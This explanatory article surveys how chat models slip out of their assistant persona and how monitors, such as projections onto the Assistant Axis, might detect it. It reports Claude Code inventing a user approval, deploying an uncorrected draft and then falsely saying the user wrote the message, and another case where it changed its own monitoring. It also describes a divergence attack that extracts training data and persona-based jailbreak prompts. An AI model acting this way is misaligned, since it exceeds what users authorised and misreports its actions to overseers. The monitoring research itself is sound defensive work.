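# Detecting at runtime when a chat model has slipped out of its assistant persona

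## Base models, post-training and the assistant persona

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models whose developers have trained them to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. The underlying model can predict text of every kind, and it sometimes slips out of that character. It may take on another personality, continue a document instead of answering the user, or write the user's lines as well as its own. A developer would want to detect this while the model is still writing, before a user reads the output or a software agent acts on it. Detection requires a measurable sign that the model has left the assistant persona, and what could serve as a sign depends on how training created that persona.

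### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that came next in a large collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. A model with only this training is called a base model.

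In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence: "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, replies with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates his terms began and ended. The base model's rambling is not a malfunction, since many web pages read like that.

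A base model asked for the capital of France might respond with more questions, about Germany, Italy and the UK, because quizzes look like that. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how the same model gives the right answer when "User:" comes before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The model then goes on to write the user's next question, because nothing yet keeps it to one side of the conversation. The layout of the text is therefore enough to produce a rough assistant before any further training.

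Post-training makes the assistant the model's default persona. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on examples of good answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes the model towards whole responses that people (or a model of their preferences) rate more highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. During instruction fine-tuning, developers usually mask the prompt, so the model is directly trained to predict responses but not what users type.

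A chat template is code that turns a conversation's list of messages into one sequence of tokens for the model. It puts a special token and the name of a role before each message, and another special token after it to close the turn. The traditional roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user and assistant. In Lambert's example, the developer uses the system message to request a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template then opens an assistant turn, which the model fills in token by token. When the model produces the end-of-turn token, the software stops it and waits for the user.

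Models have to learn this format. In an exercise in Lambert's book, readers fine-tune a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, and print its output during training. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. A few hundred steps later, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should.

Role tags give a chat model very strong hints about who is speaking, but they don't enforce a separation between speakers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that a model receives its instructions, the user's questions, retrieved web pages and its own earlier reasoning as a single stream of tokens, and that the tags are just more tokens in it. Without the tags, the model returns to its older behaviour of continuing a document. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6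 a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting. The model closed a quotation mark and went on to write the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for Python code, apparently treating the request as a line inside such a file.

### The persona selection model

That example comes from a February 2026 Anthropic essay by Marks and colleagues, which describes an account of chat models that much of the work on persona monitoring relies on. To predict a novel or a forum thread well, a model has to represent the people in it, including their aims and manners. Pre-training therefore teaches the model many characters, or personas. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues don't claim that this account is original, and they credit Andreas and the pseudonymous janus (both 2022), Hubinger and colleagues and Shanahan and colleagues (both 2023),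 Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025).

The more formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats post-training as updating on evidence. The base model carries a spread of hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example, an input x with an answer y, shifts weight towards the hypotheses on which the Assistant would say y. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

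P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) × P(persona).

On this account, training a model to insert security holes into code when nobody asked for insecure code makes malicious and sarcastic personas more likely, which is why the model also becomes hostile in conversations unrelated to code. The trained model still has a range of possible personas, and the text of the conversation narrows that range further. This matters for monitoring because a long conversation can shift the model's persona without changing its weights.

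One reader, commenting on *The Persona Selection Model*, objected that most of its evidence would have seemed to fit the theory even if the results had come out the other way. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed pleasant after learning to write it would also have looked like a success for the theory. The reader argued that the theory should be judged on surprising predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the insecure code examples look deliberate, and pointed to another experiment, in which a model trained on archaic bird names answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The reader conceded that this result was harder to explain away.

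If post-training selects from what a model learned in pre-training, a base model should be able to recognise traits of a post-trained one. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested this by secretly instructing a chat model to wish the user harm while acting helpfully, then removing every answer that revealed the harmful intention. The base model computed how likely each remaining answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, and again after a neutral description. Summed over 30 answers, the difference separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When asked directly which assistant had written the answers, the chat model scored 0.36. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM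 Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits, extracted from a model early in pre-training, still steer the same traits after post-training. Both results support the claim that base and post-trained models share internal mechanisms for representing characters, but they don't show that there is nothing more to the models than characters.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is. The views they lay out range from the model being an alien agent that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask, to it being something like an operating system, with no goals, that runs a simulation in which the Assistant lives. Some of their observations count against the purest form of the second view. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model finish the user's sentence. It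 wrote "heads", the result that would give it the task it preferred, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically split the probability about evenly between the two results. The Assistant's traits evidently affect text that the Assistant is not speaking, so a chat model that has dropped its persona may not behave exactly like its base model, which is a problem for any detector that assumes it will.

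The account may also become less accurate over time. It assumes that post-training mostly draws out what is already in the model, and Lambert expects this to hold only for lighter post-training, now that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute. Marks and colleagues agree that the assumption may weaken, though they had not found that their account predicted behaviour any less well over the course of 2025.

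### Three kinds of slip

A slip here means any departure from the assistant persona that neither the operator nor the user requested. For example, a model that plays a pirate at a user's request has not slipped.

Persona drift occurs when a chat model slips from its Assistant persona into another character or manner, such as that of a mystic or a flatterer who confirms whatever the user believes. Drift is often gradual, because each out-of-character reply stays in the context and makes another more likely. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training steers models towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it".

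In base-model-like generation, the model continues a document, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the notebook, instead of answering as a character. The cat request had no chat template, but the same thing can happen in a properly formatted conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* says that models should not be expected to always stay in character.

In the remaining kind of slip, the model writes as the wrong speaker. It fails to end its turn and writes the user's reply, which an agent may then obey. Users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code reported this to Young, in *Edward James Young's Shortform*. Faulty training data can cause it. *AuditBench* (2026) traced one case to training examples that had a user's turn attached to the end of the assistant's. A model can also continue as the assistant under the user's role tag. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*,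 made 11 open models write under that tag, and the models often repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. On school maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B never produced a realistic user follow-up when it always took the most likely token, and did so 22% of the time with more random sampling.

There is no strong reason to expect one signal to catch all of these failures. Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis, a direction inside the model, by comparing the model's default answers with its answers while playing other characters. Every example was of someone talking, so we won't know where notebook metadata falls on the axis until someone measures it. A classifier that looks for strange or harmful text would miss an invented user message such as "Yes, please commit", which is polite, sensible and on topic. A crude search for stray role markers might catch that message, but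 it would miss a model that flatters the user. For now, evidence that a monitor detects persona drift doesn't show that it detects the other failures.

### Scores, thresholds and runtime

Some monitors read the text and others read the model's internals. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, often dozens, and at each layer it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for that token. These vectors are its activations. The residual stream is the running vector that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding to it.

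If a direction in that space corresponds to something of interest, the simplest measurement is a projection, which says how far an activation extends along the direction. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three will do for an example. Take the direction (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so dividing by 3 gives the unit vector (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). For a token with activation (3, 0, 3), multiply matching entries and add:

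3 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 4.

A second token, with activation (1, −2, 1), gets 2/3 − 2/3 + 2/3 = 2/3. If high values correspond to the Assistant, the second token is much further from the Assistant than the first.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. In ordinary chat logs, the user's text differs from the assistant's in style as well as in its role tag, so a probe trained on them could learn either difference. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping identical web text in each of five role tags, so that only the tag differed.

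Each of these methods produces a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the monitor in the example would flag the second token but not the first. The true positive rate is the share of real slips that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags by mistake. If 10 responses in 1,000 are slips, and a monitor flags 8 of those along with 20 of the 990 normal ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is about 2%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. The rates are hard to interpret without their unit, because wrongly flagging 2% of tokens, 2% of responses or 2% of conversations produces very different numbers of false alarms.

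A runtime detector must produce its score while the model is still generating tokens, using only the tokens so far. Many monitors don't meet this requirement. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), mainstream open-source safety classifiers judge a response only once it is complete. Chat services show users each token almost as soon as the model produces it, so by then the user may already have read the harmful part, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues. Amram's method is also better suited to an audit than to a live conversation. At least in its strong form, it pools 30 answers, and a single answer often separates the hypotheses only weakly.

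*TRACE* (2026) shows what a score that meets the demand can look like, although its target is harmful content and not lost personas. At each token i a small network reads the activations and outputs a hazard qᵢ between 0 and 1. The running risk after t tokens is

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ),

and the system can stop generation when Rₜ crosses a threshold. The risk can only rise. With a constant hazard of one in a thousand it reaches about 0.39 after 500 tokens, so a long and harmless answer could trip an alarm that a short one never would, unless training drives the hazard on normal text very close to zero. Nor does the moment of crossing show where the trouble began, because the training labels apply to whole responses and not to tokens.

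## What a slip looks like in practice

Measuring how many slips a detector catches requires a collection of known slips. The recorded cases come from deliberate attacks, laboratory experiments, donated coding sessions and users' complaints. They differ considerably in what the model wrote and how people noticed the slip.

### Continuing a document

The clearest early case of a chat model generating text like a base model involved gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that made it "diverge" from chatbot-style answers and produce typical internet text. In ordinary use, the model had seemed to reproduce almost none of its training data. To check whether the diverged model was copying, they searched for its output in nine terabytes of public web data. They recovered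 more than ten thousand training examples with about $200 of queries. The diverged model emitted training data 150 times as often as in normal use and three times as often as the base model, so it did not behave exactly like a base model.

The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other production model they tested. Several other people came across the same behaviour in early August but didn't realise they were reading training data.

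A filter for memorised text would be a poor detector of this kind of slip. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open base models and found that between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output matched known web text for at least 50 tokens in a row. Nearly all the text a base model writes when it continues a document is new, so the filter would miss it.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes a similar test, with 3,750 trials of an attack that fills the model's context with repeated tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged in about 69% of trials, and the Gemini 2.5 models in about 59%. When a model didn't diverge, it had often refused to repeat the content or misunderstood the request. About 0.2% of the diverged text matched training data, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content. If the 0.2% is a share of responses,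 it comes to four or five out of roughly 2,200. A developer who watched only for leaked training data would therefore miss almost all of these divergences. The report doesn't define divergence, so the 59% may include gibberish as well as document-like text.

It is hard to tell whether the decline from 69% to 59% continued, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives no figures for divergence or memorisation. It lists "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" among the model's main risks but gives no figure for that either.

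A chat model can slip without an attack, because it tends to go back to continuing documents when its chat format is missing. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) used this tendency to generate text resembling the unpublished pre-training data of Meta's Llama 3.2, which was to be mixed into later training to reduce how much the model forgot. The paper prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, with only the special token that marks the start of a text. The model wrote pre-training-like documents, one of which opened with the title of a randomised controlled trial. This is an easy way to make test cases for a detector, but the samples lack a conversation as well as an assistant, so a detector could score well on them just by checking whether the chat template is absent.

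Stray text has also come from deployed models. In July 2026, forum users writing in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* shared prompts that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produce it. One sample is a transcript with numbered turns, in which a user talks about a therapist's advice to confront a brother. Commenters disagreed about whether the text came from pre-training or post-training. One noted that the outputs tended to concern mental illness, sycophancy and similar subjects, and suspected a safety-focused stage of post-training. If that is right, a chat model can slip out of its persona and produce the kind of text that was used to train that persona. A classifier that had learned to recognise web pages and source code would be unlikely to flag a sensitive conversation about family and therapy.

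*What Claude Saw Below*, an account from August 2026, describes a mixture of slips that appeared after its author gave Claude an open-ended prompt and regenerated the response. The outputs included mathematical operations, unintelligible fragments and a request to make a story about a duck darker and more mature. Claude then produced a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant" about a paper the author had written with a brother. The subject suggests that information Claude had saved about the author was still shaping the text. The dialogue also shows how one kind of slip can turn into another, since a model that has started continuing documents may continue one that is a chat log.

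### Writing the user's part

An invented user message does more damage when the model is an agent that can act on it. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* describes how Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst typos. Claude Code found five, then wrote a message to itself: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the uncorrected draft. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude Code replied that Dwyer had written the message.

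In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argued that this bug is distinct from hallucination and from missing permission boundaries. The distinction has some merit, because the only thing wrong with the message was that the model wrote it instead of the user. A rule that the user must approve every deployment fails if the model can write the approval. But permissions still matter, because a system that took approvals through a separate button would have stopped the deployment whatever the model wrote.

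Young and another user saw similar behaviour over a couple of days in April 2026, while Claude Code was running unattended in a loop to monitor training runs. Between checks, it wrote messages to itself that began with "Human:". Some contained requests to change the monitoring, and Claude Code made the changes.

In a developer forum thread, *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, users reported the same problem with a Google model, which wrote their next prompt for them. In one example, the model wrote a user message congratulating itself on using the context correctly. One person said that instructing the model not to simulate the user's prompts helped somewhat. Another noticed that every case they had seen involved a question about supplied context, and guessed that the model had been trained on too many long examples of that sort.

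These are anecdotes, but Dwyer's exchange suggests that asking the model who wrote a message is an unreliable check. The software around the model can instead record which tokens the model generated and which the user typed.

The experiment by Shekkizhar and colleagues, in which 11 open models wrote under the user's role tag, gives a better idea of what an invented message is likely to contain. The researchers counted a message as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Another language model sorted the outputs, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Each model family had its own habit:

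| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer again | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Plans for answering, as the assistant | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Very short or empty text | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Malformed text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

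A monitor could catch most of the repetition by comparing new text with the existing conversation. The plausible follow-ups are the dangerous ones, and they become much more common under conditions such as more random sampling or unfinished answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b produced genuine follow-ups 47% of the time at the highest randomness setting tested. When the researchers removed the last quarter of GLM-4.7's answers to school maths problems, its follow-up rate rose from 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer."

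Training can also have the same effect unintentionally. Shekkizhar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on multi-turn conversations to make it a better collaborator, training it only on the assistant's turns. Its rate of genuine follow-ups on one instruction-following test rose from 1% to 48%, while its accuracy on school maths fell from 63% to 40%. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept its accuracy and reached a follow-up rate of 10%. Developers who improve a model's conversational skill may also make its invented users harder to spot.

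The researchers inserted the user's tag themselves, so the experiment shows what a model writes once it is in the wrong role, but not how often it slips into that role unprompted.

### Drifting into another manner

Evidence on persona drift is more systematic. Some drift occurs in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but it also appears in ordinary programming work. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent. The sessions ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

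To measure drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copied the model's context at a chosen point, put an unrelated question to the copy and then discarded it. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. They asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length, to separate the effect of real work from the effect of a long context. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing which context had come before it. The drift gap is

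Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session,

so a positive gap means that the session moved the model away from its usual assistant manner. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

The main comparison ran 23 models from ten organisations through one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Kimi K2.6, tested at a single point, reached +1.00. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the model's maker nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap.

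A small gap does not always mean a stable persona. Llama 3.3 70B does look stable, scoring about 2.6 in both conditions. Claude Opus 4.1 had a similarly small gap of −0.05 (0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session), but its scores were near the bottom of the scale, with little room to fall. Ding and colleagues call the Opus 4.1 result the most pressing open question in their data, and these low scores may explain much of it.

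The drift is mild. After filler, the model typically answered the question about programming languages by saying it had no preferences. After hours of debugging, the same model chose Python and praised its instant feedback loop. The scoring scheme treats the first answer as fully assistant-like and the second as drifted, although some developers might be happy with either. The models still identified as AI assistants, and scores barely moved on questions about what the model was, such as its name or whether it was a person. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 on those questions and 0.61 on questions about the model as a programmer.

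When asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, four Anthropic models broke that format more often after the session than after filler. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far more, at least ten times as much in the worst cases. Newer models mostly handled such strict formats well.

In the 23-model comparison, Claude had written the assistant's side of the session, so models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were reading another model's words as their own. The test therefore measures, at least in part, how readily a model picks up Claude's manner. Ding and colleagues note that none of the 23 models has been tested for drift in its own sessions.

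They then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions and found an average gap of only 0.165 points. When judges from five model families scored a sample, they disagreed on whether the average gap was positive or negative, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges did agree on which models drifted more, so the size of the effect is much less certain than the ranking. An extension in September 2026 found large differences among newer models. The gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, almost zero for GPT-6, and in between for Claude Fable 5.1.

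The timing of the drift may be the most useful result for anyone building a monitor. In the 57-session data, the gap was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly afterwards. In the representative session, some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, neither removed the drift nor made it worse. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had about as much effect as the real history, so the drift seems to come more from exposure to this kind of material than from a slow accumulation of replies.

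This suggests that drift may not always be gradual. A monitor that compared each reply with earlier replies in the same session could miss the change, because those replies may already have drifted. It would need a baseline from outside the session.

### Models talking to models

Agents increasingly converse with other agents, with no human there to redirect the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied pairs of models that debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Some pairs were two copies of one model, and others were two different models. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic, so that the remaining differences reflected how a model wrote and argued more than the topic itself.

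Conversations between copies began in roughly the same region and moved apart over time, each model towards its own end region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. Their score for how separate a region is divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model scored above one, from 1.50 to 4.08, which they read as a sign of separation. But with the definitions they give, the score for model A and its nearest neighbour B works out as

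S = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A,

where W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two sets of endpoints and D is the distance between their centres. It can never fall below one, and two identical regions would score 2. The score alone therefore says little. Reruns are better evidence: when the researchers repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the conversations returned to similar regions, and the models still separated when they had neutral roles instead of opposing sides.

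When different models talked to each other, their styles tended to converge, though some models changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. An agent's manner can therefore change because of who it is talking to, even without a malicious prompt.

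A more extreme case comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, which Ko and Geiping recount. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with very few words. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Its last stage is clearly not normal assistance, but it is much harder to detect when a debater has picked up another model's turns of phrase. It isn't clear that this subtler change is a slip, since a model could move towards its partner's style and remain a good assistant.

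### How often slips happen

None of this work gives a rate of slips in ordinary traffic. The Gemini figure of 59% is the success rate of an attack. The volunteers who donated coding sessions to Ding and colleagues came disproportionately from one professional network, and the drift scores are based on questions the researchers added, not on replies to the users. Forum reports can't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many Claude Code sessions ran without an invented message like those Dwyer and Young described.

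The reports are also biased towards slips that people notice. A user will complain when an agent publishes a draft without permission, but may be pleased when a model gradually becomes more flattering.

Slips may also cluster by type of use. Young's cases all came from unattended monitoring loops, and the Gemini forum cases came from questions about supplied context. The average rate over all traffic could be low even if one kind of deployment failed often, so a useful survey would have to report rates for each type of use.

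Model providers have the logs for such a survey, but the sample would need to be large. If a provider examined 300,000 randomly chosen responses and found no slips, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 100,000. This bound assumes that the examination would have caught every slip.

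## Measuring position along the Assistant Axis

A survey of slips across 300,000 responses needs a score that software can compute for each one, since few providers would have people read them all. The best-studied candidate is the projection of a model's activations onto the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026. The axis runs from the average of many characters the model has played to the default Assistant, so a low projection may mean that the model has slipped into another character.

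### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 human and non-human roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role, Claude wrote five system prompts telling a chat model to play it. Claude also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Asking every question under each of a role's prompts gives 1,200 responses per role.

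The open chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B produced the responses. Each model also answered the 240 questions as the default Assistant, once with no system prompt and once under each of four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", which gave another 1,200 responses per model.

A model told to play a ghost may refuse, or may answer as an AI with a slightly spooky manner. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 mini grade each response from 0 (refusal) to 3 (fully in the role, with no mention of being an AI). They discarded responses that didn't express the role and separated the rest into partial and full role-play. They used a role only if it had at least ten partial responses or at least ten full ones.

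They then averaged the residual stream over the response tokens to get one vector per role. Call the vectors for full role-play r₁ to r_K, and call the average for the default Assistant d. The axis is

a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K.

The subtraction removes much of what the two sets of responses share, such as the questions they answer. Averaging over many roles cancels much of what is peculiar to any one role, like a pirate's vocabulary. Lu and colleagues computed an axis at every layer and took most of their measurements at the middle layer.

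### From a direction to a runtime score

A response's score is the average projection of its tokens onto v, the axis scaled to length 1. For n tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ,

s = (h₁·v + h₂·v + … + hₙ·v) / n.

A monitor can update this average as each token arrives, using one dot product on activations the model has already computed. It needs access to those activations, so anyone who uses a closed model through an interface that returns only text can't run it. Running it live on an open model is easy enough. Anthropic's summary of the research directs readers to *Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026), a public demo where visitors can chat with Llama 3.3 70B and view its activations along the axis.

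The raw score has no natural zero and its scale differs between models. One simple fix is to rescale it so that the average default response gets 1 and the average role gets 0. If r̄ is the mean of the role vectors, the rescaled score is

z = (s − r̄·v) / (d·v − r̄·v).

Averaging over a whole turn can hide a slip at the end of it, which is where a model that fails to stop would write the user's next message. Suppose, for illustration, that the default average is 20 and the role average is 10. A model writes 180 tokens at its usual 20, then slips and writes 20 more at 5. The response averages 18.5, so its z is 0.85, which looks normal, but the last 20 tokens have a z of −0.5. A shorter window would show the slip sooner but be noisier, and the published drift results all use whole-turn averages.

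Lu and colleagues chose a floor for activation capping, their method of holding a model near its default, but they didn't propose an alarm threshold. The floor would be useless as one because it is close to the average Assistant response, so roughly half of all ordinary responses would fall below it.

A projection onto one direction can also pick up some of a response's content and syntax. Lu and colleagues ran PCA (described below) on their role vectors and found that the resulting directions explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in 18,777 ordinary Assistant responses. They think the rest mostly reflects content and syntax. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which also projects responses onto role directions, warns that differences in wording, length and answer structure can drive average projections.

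### The first principal component

The idea for the axis came from a different calculation, principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, PC1 of the role vectors had bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, analysts and researchers towards the other. The positions of individual roles along PC1 were also similar across models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models.

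The default Assistant was not among the vectors in this analysis. When Lu and colleagues later projected it onto PC1, it landed 3% of the way in from the edge of the range of roles. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the way in. This is better evidence than the axis itself that likeness to the Assistant is a major way in which characters differ inside the model, because the axis is constructed to separate the default from the average role and would do so even if the difference were trivial.

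PC1 and the axis point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The angle between them could still be as large as about 45 degrees, so they are not interchangeable. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector (the difference of averages defined above) because PC1 may not mean the same thing in another model. For example, in Llama 3.1 70B, an older relative of one of their three models, the default Assistant did not fall at either end of PC1.

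PC1 also depends on which roles are included in the PCA. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used social roles graded in five levels from small to large scale. The resulting PC1 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to a direction built from those levels, so a monitor based on it would have measured social scale. The default assistant sat around level three in Qwen and level four in Llama. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) used this dependence deliberately, applying PCA to persona vectors and testing PC1 as a score for deception and sycophancy.

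The contrast vector also depends on the choice of roles, because a different list would have a different average. But one end of the comparison is always the default Assistant, which a monitor for slips needs.

### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects persona by adding a multiple of it to the activations at a middle layer, at every token, while the model wrote. If the axis only correlated with persona, this should have no particular effect.

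For the test, they chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and lawyer, which the models normally play while still admitting to being an AI. They asked questions like "What is your name?" When told to be a debugger, Qwen ordinarily gave its name as Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it called itself C-17 and wrote of praying "to the god of the code".

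All three models took on new identities more readily as the push grew. Qwen mostly invented human identities, Gemma's were more often non-human, and Llama's were about evenly split. Under the strongest push, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the question.

Steering in the other direction, towards the Assistant, made the models harder to misuse. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone who would help with a harmful request, such as an extremist or a fraudster. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without the persona. Steering reduced the harmful answers significantly. In most cases the model still engaged with the question and gave harmless advice instead of refusing. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with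 a human on 92% of a sample of 200.

So the direction has a causal effect on which character the model plays. This does not guarantee that a slip will produce a low reading, because a model might also leave its persona in a way that barely changes its projection on this axis.

### Which conversations drift

To see how the score changes over a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each of these four kinds, they wrote short backstories for five users and had a model generate 20 topics per user. This produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each pairing of models. The model under test had no system prompt.

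In coding and writing conversations, the average score drifted only slightly and stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, it ended up much lower for all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted on writing tasks, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy.

The finding that the model's position stays stable during coding covers only short chats. Ding and colleagues found drift in much longer coding sessions, but they measured it by grading answers rather than reading activations, so it isn't known whether measuring position along the axis would have detected it.

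A more basic difficulty in using these curves to validate a detector is that Lu and colleagues identify drift here by the score itself, and nobody labelled the individual replies as in or out of persona. A warm reply to a distressed user might have a low projection and still be what a developer wants. The curves are also averages over up to 100 conversations, so a low therapy curve could mean a moderate fall in all of them or a collapse in a few. Without labels and individual scores, one can't calculate a true or false positive rate.

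To find out what determines the score, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages for each model into vectors representing their meaning, then used regression to predict the score of the reply that followed. The message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's score, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the score had moved since the model's previous reply.

They interpret this to mean that the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on the model's previous position. Some of the predictive power probably comes from topic alone, since a message about therapy already implies a lower score than one about Python. Topic may also help explain the weak result for changes. Successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, so they mostly explain differences between conversations rather than between neighbouring turns.

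The messages that kept a model near the Assistant were requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions. Those that preceded low scores fell into four groups:

- demands that the model reflect on its own workings, often with the complaint that it is hedging
- demands for an account of its experiences, such as what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out"
- requests to write in a specific voice
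- emotional disclosures from a vulnerable user

A monitor can raise false alarms when users ask for a particular voice. If a user asks for rough, ironic prose and gets it, the model hasn't slipped out of its persona, but its score still falls. A monitor could correct for this by predicting the score from the user's message and raising an alarm only when the reply scores much lower than predicted. But if therapy-like messages reliably cause harmful drift, the predicted score would also be low, and the monitor could miss the drift. Lu and colleagues didn't test a corrected score.

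If the latest message matters most, a drifted model should also recover when the conversation returns to ordinary tasks, as it did in one of the paper's examples. The user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and its score dropped. Questions about the character's background lowered the score further, while requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the score returned to the Assistant range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns.

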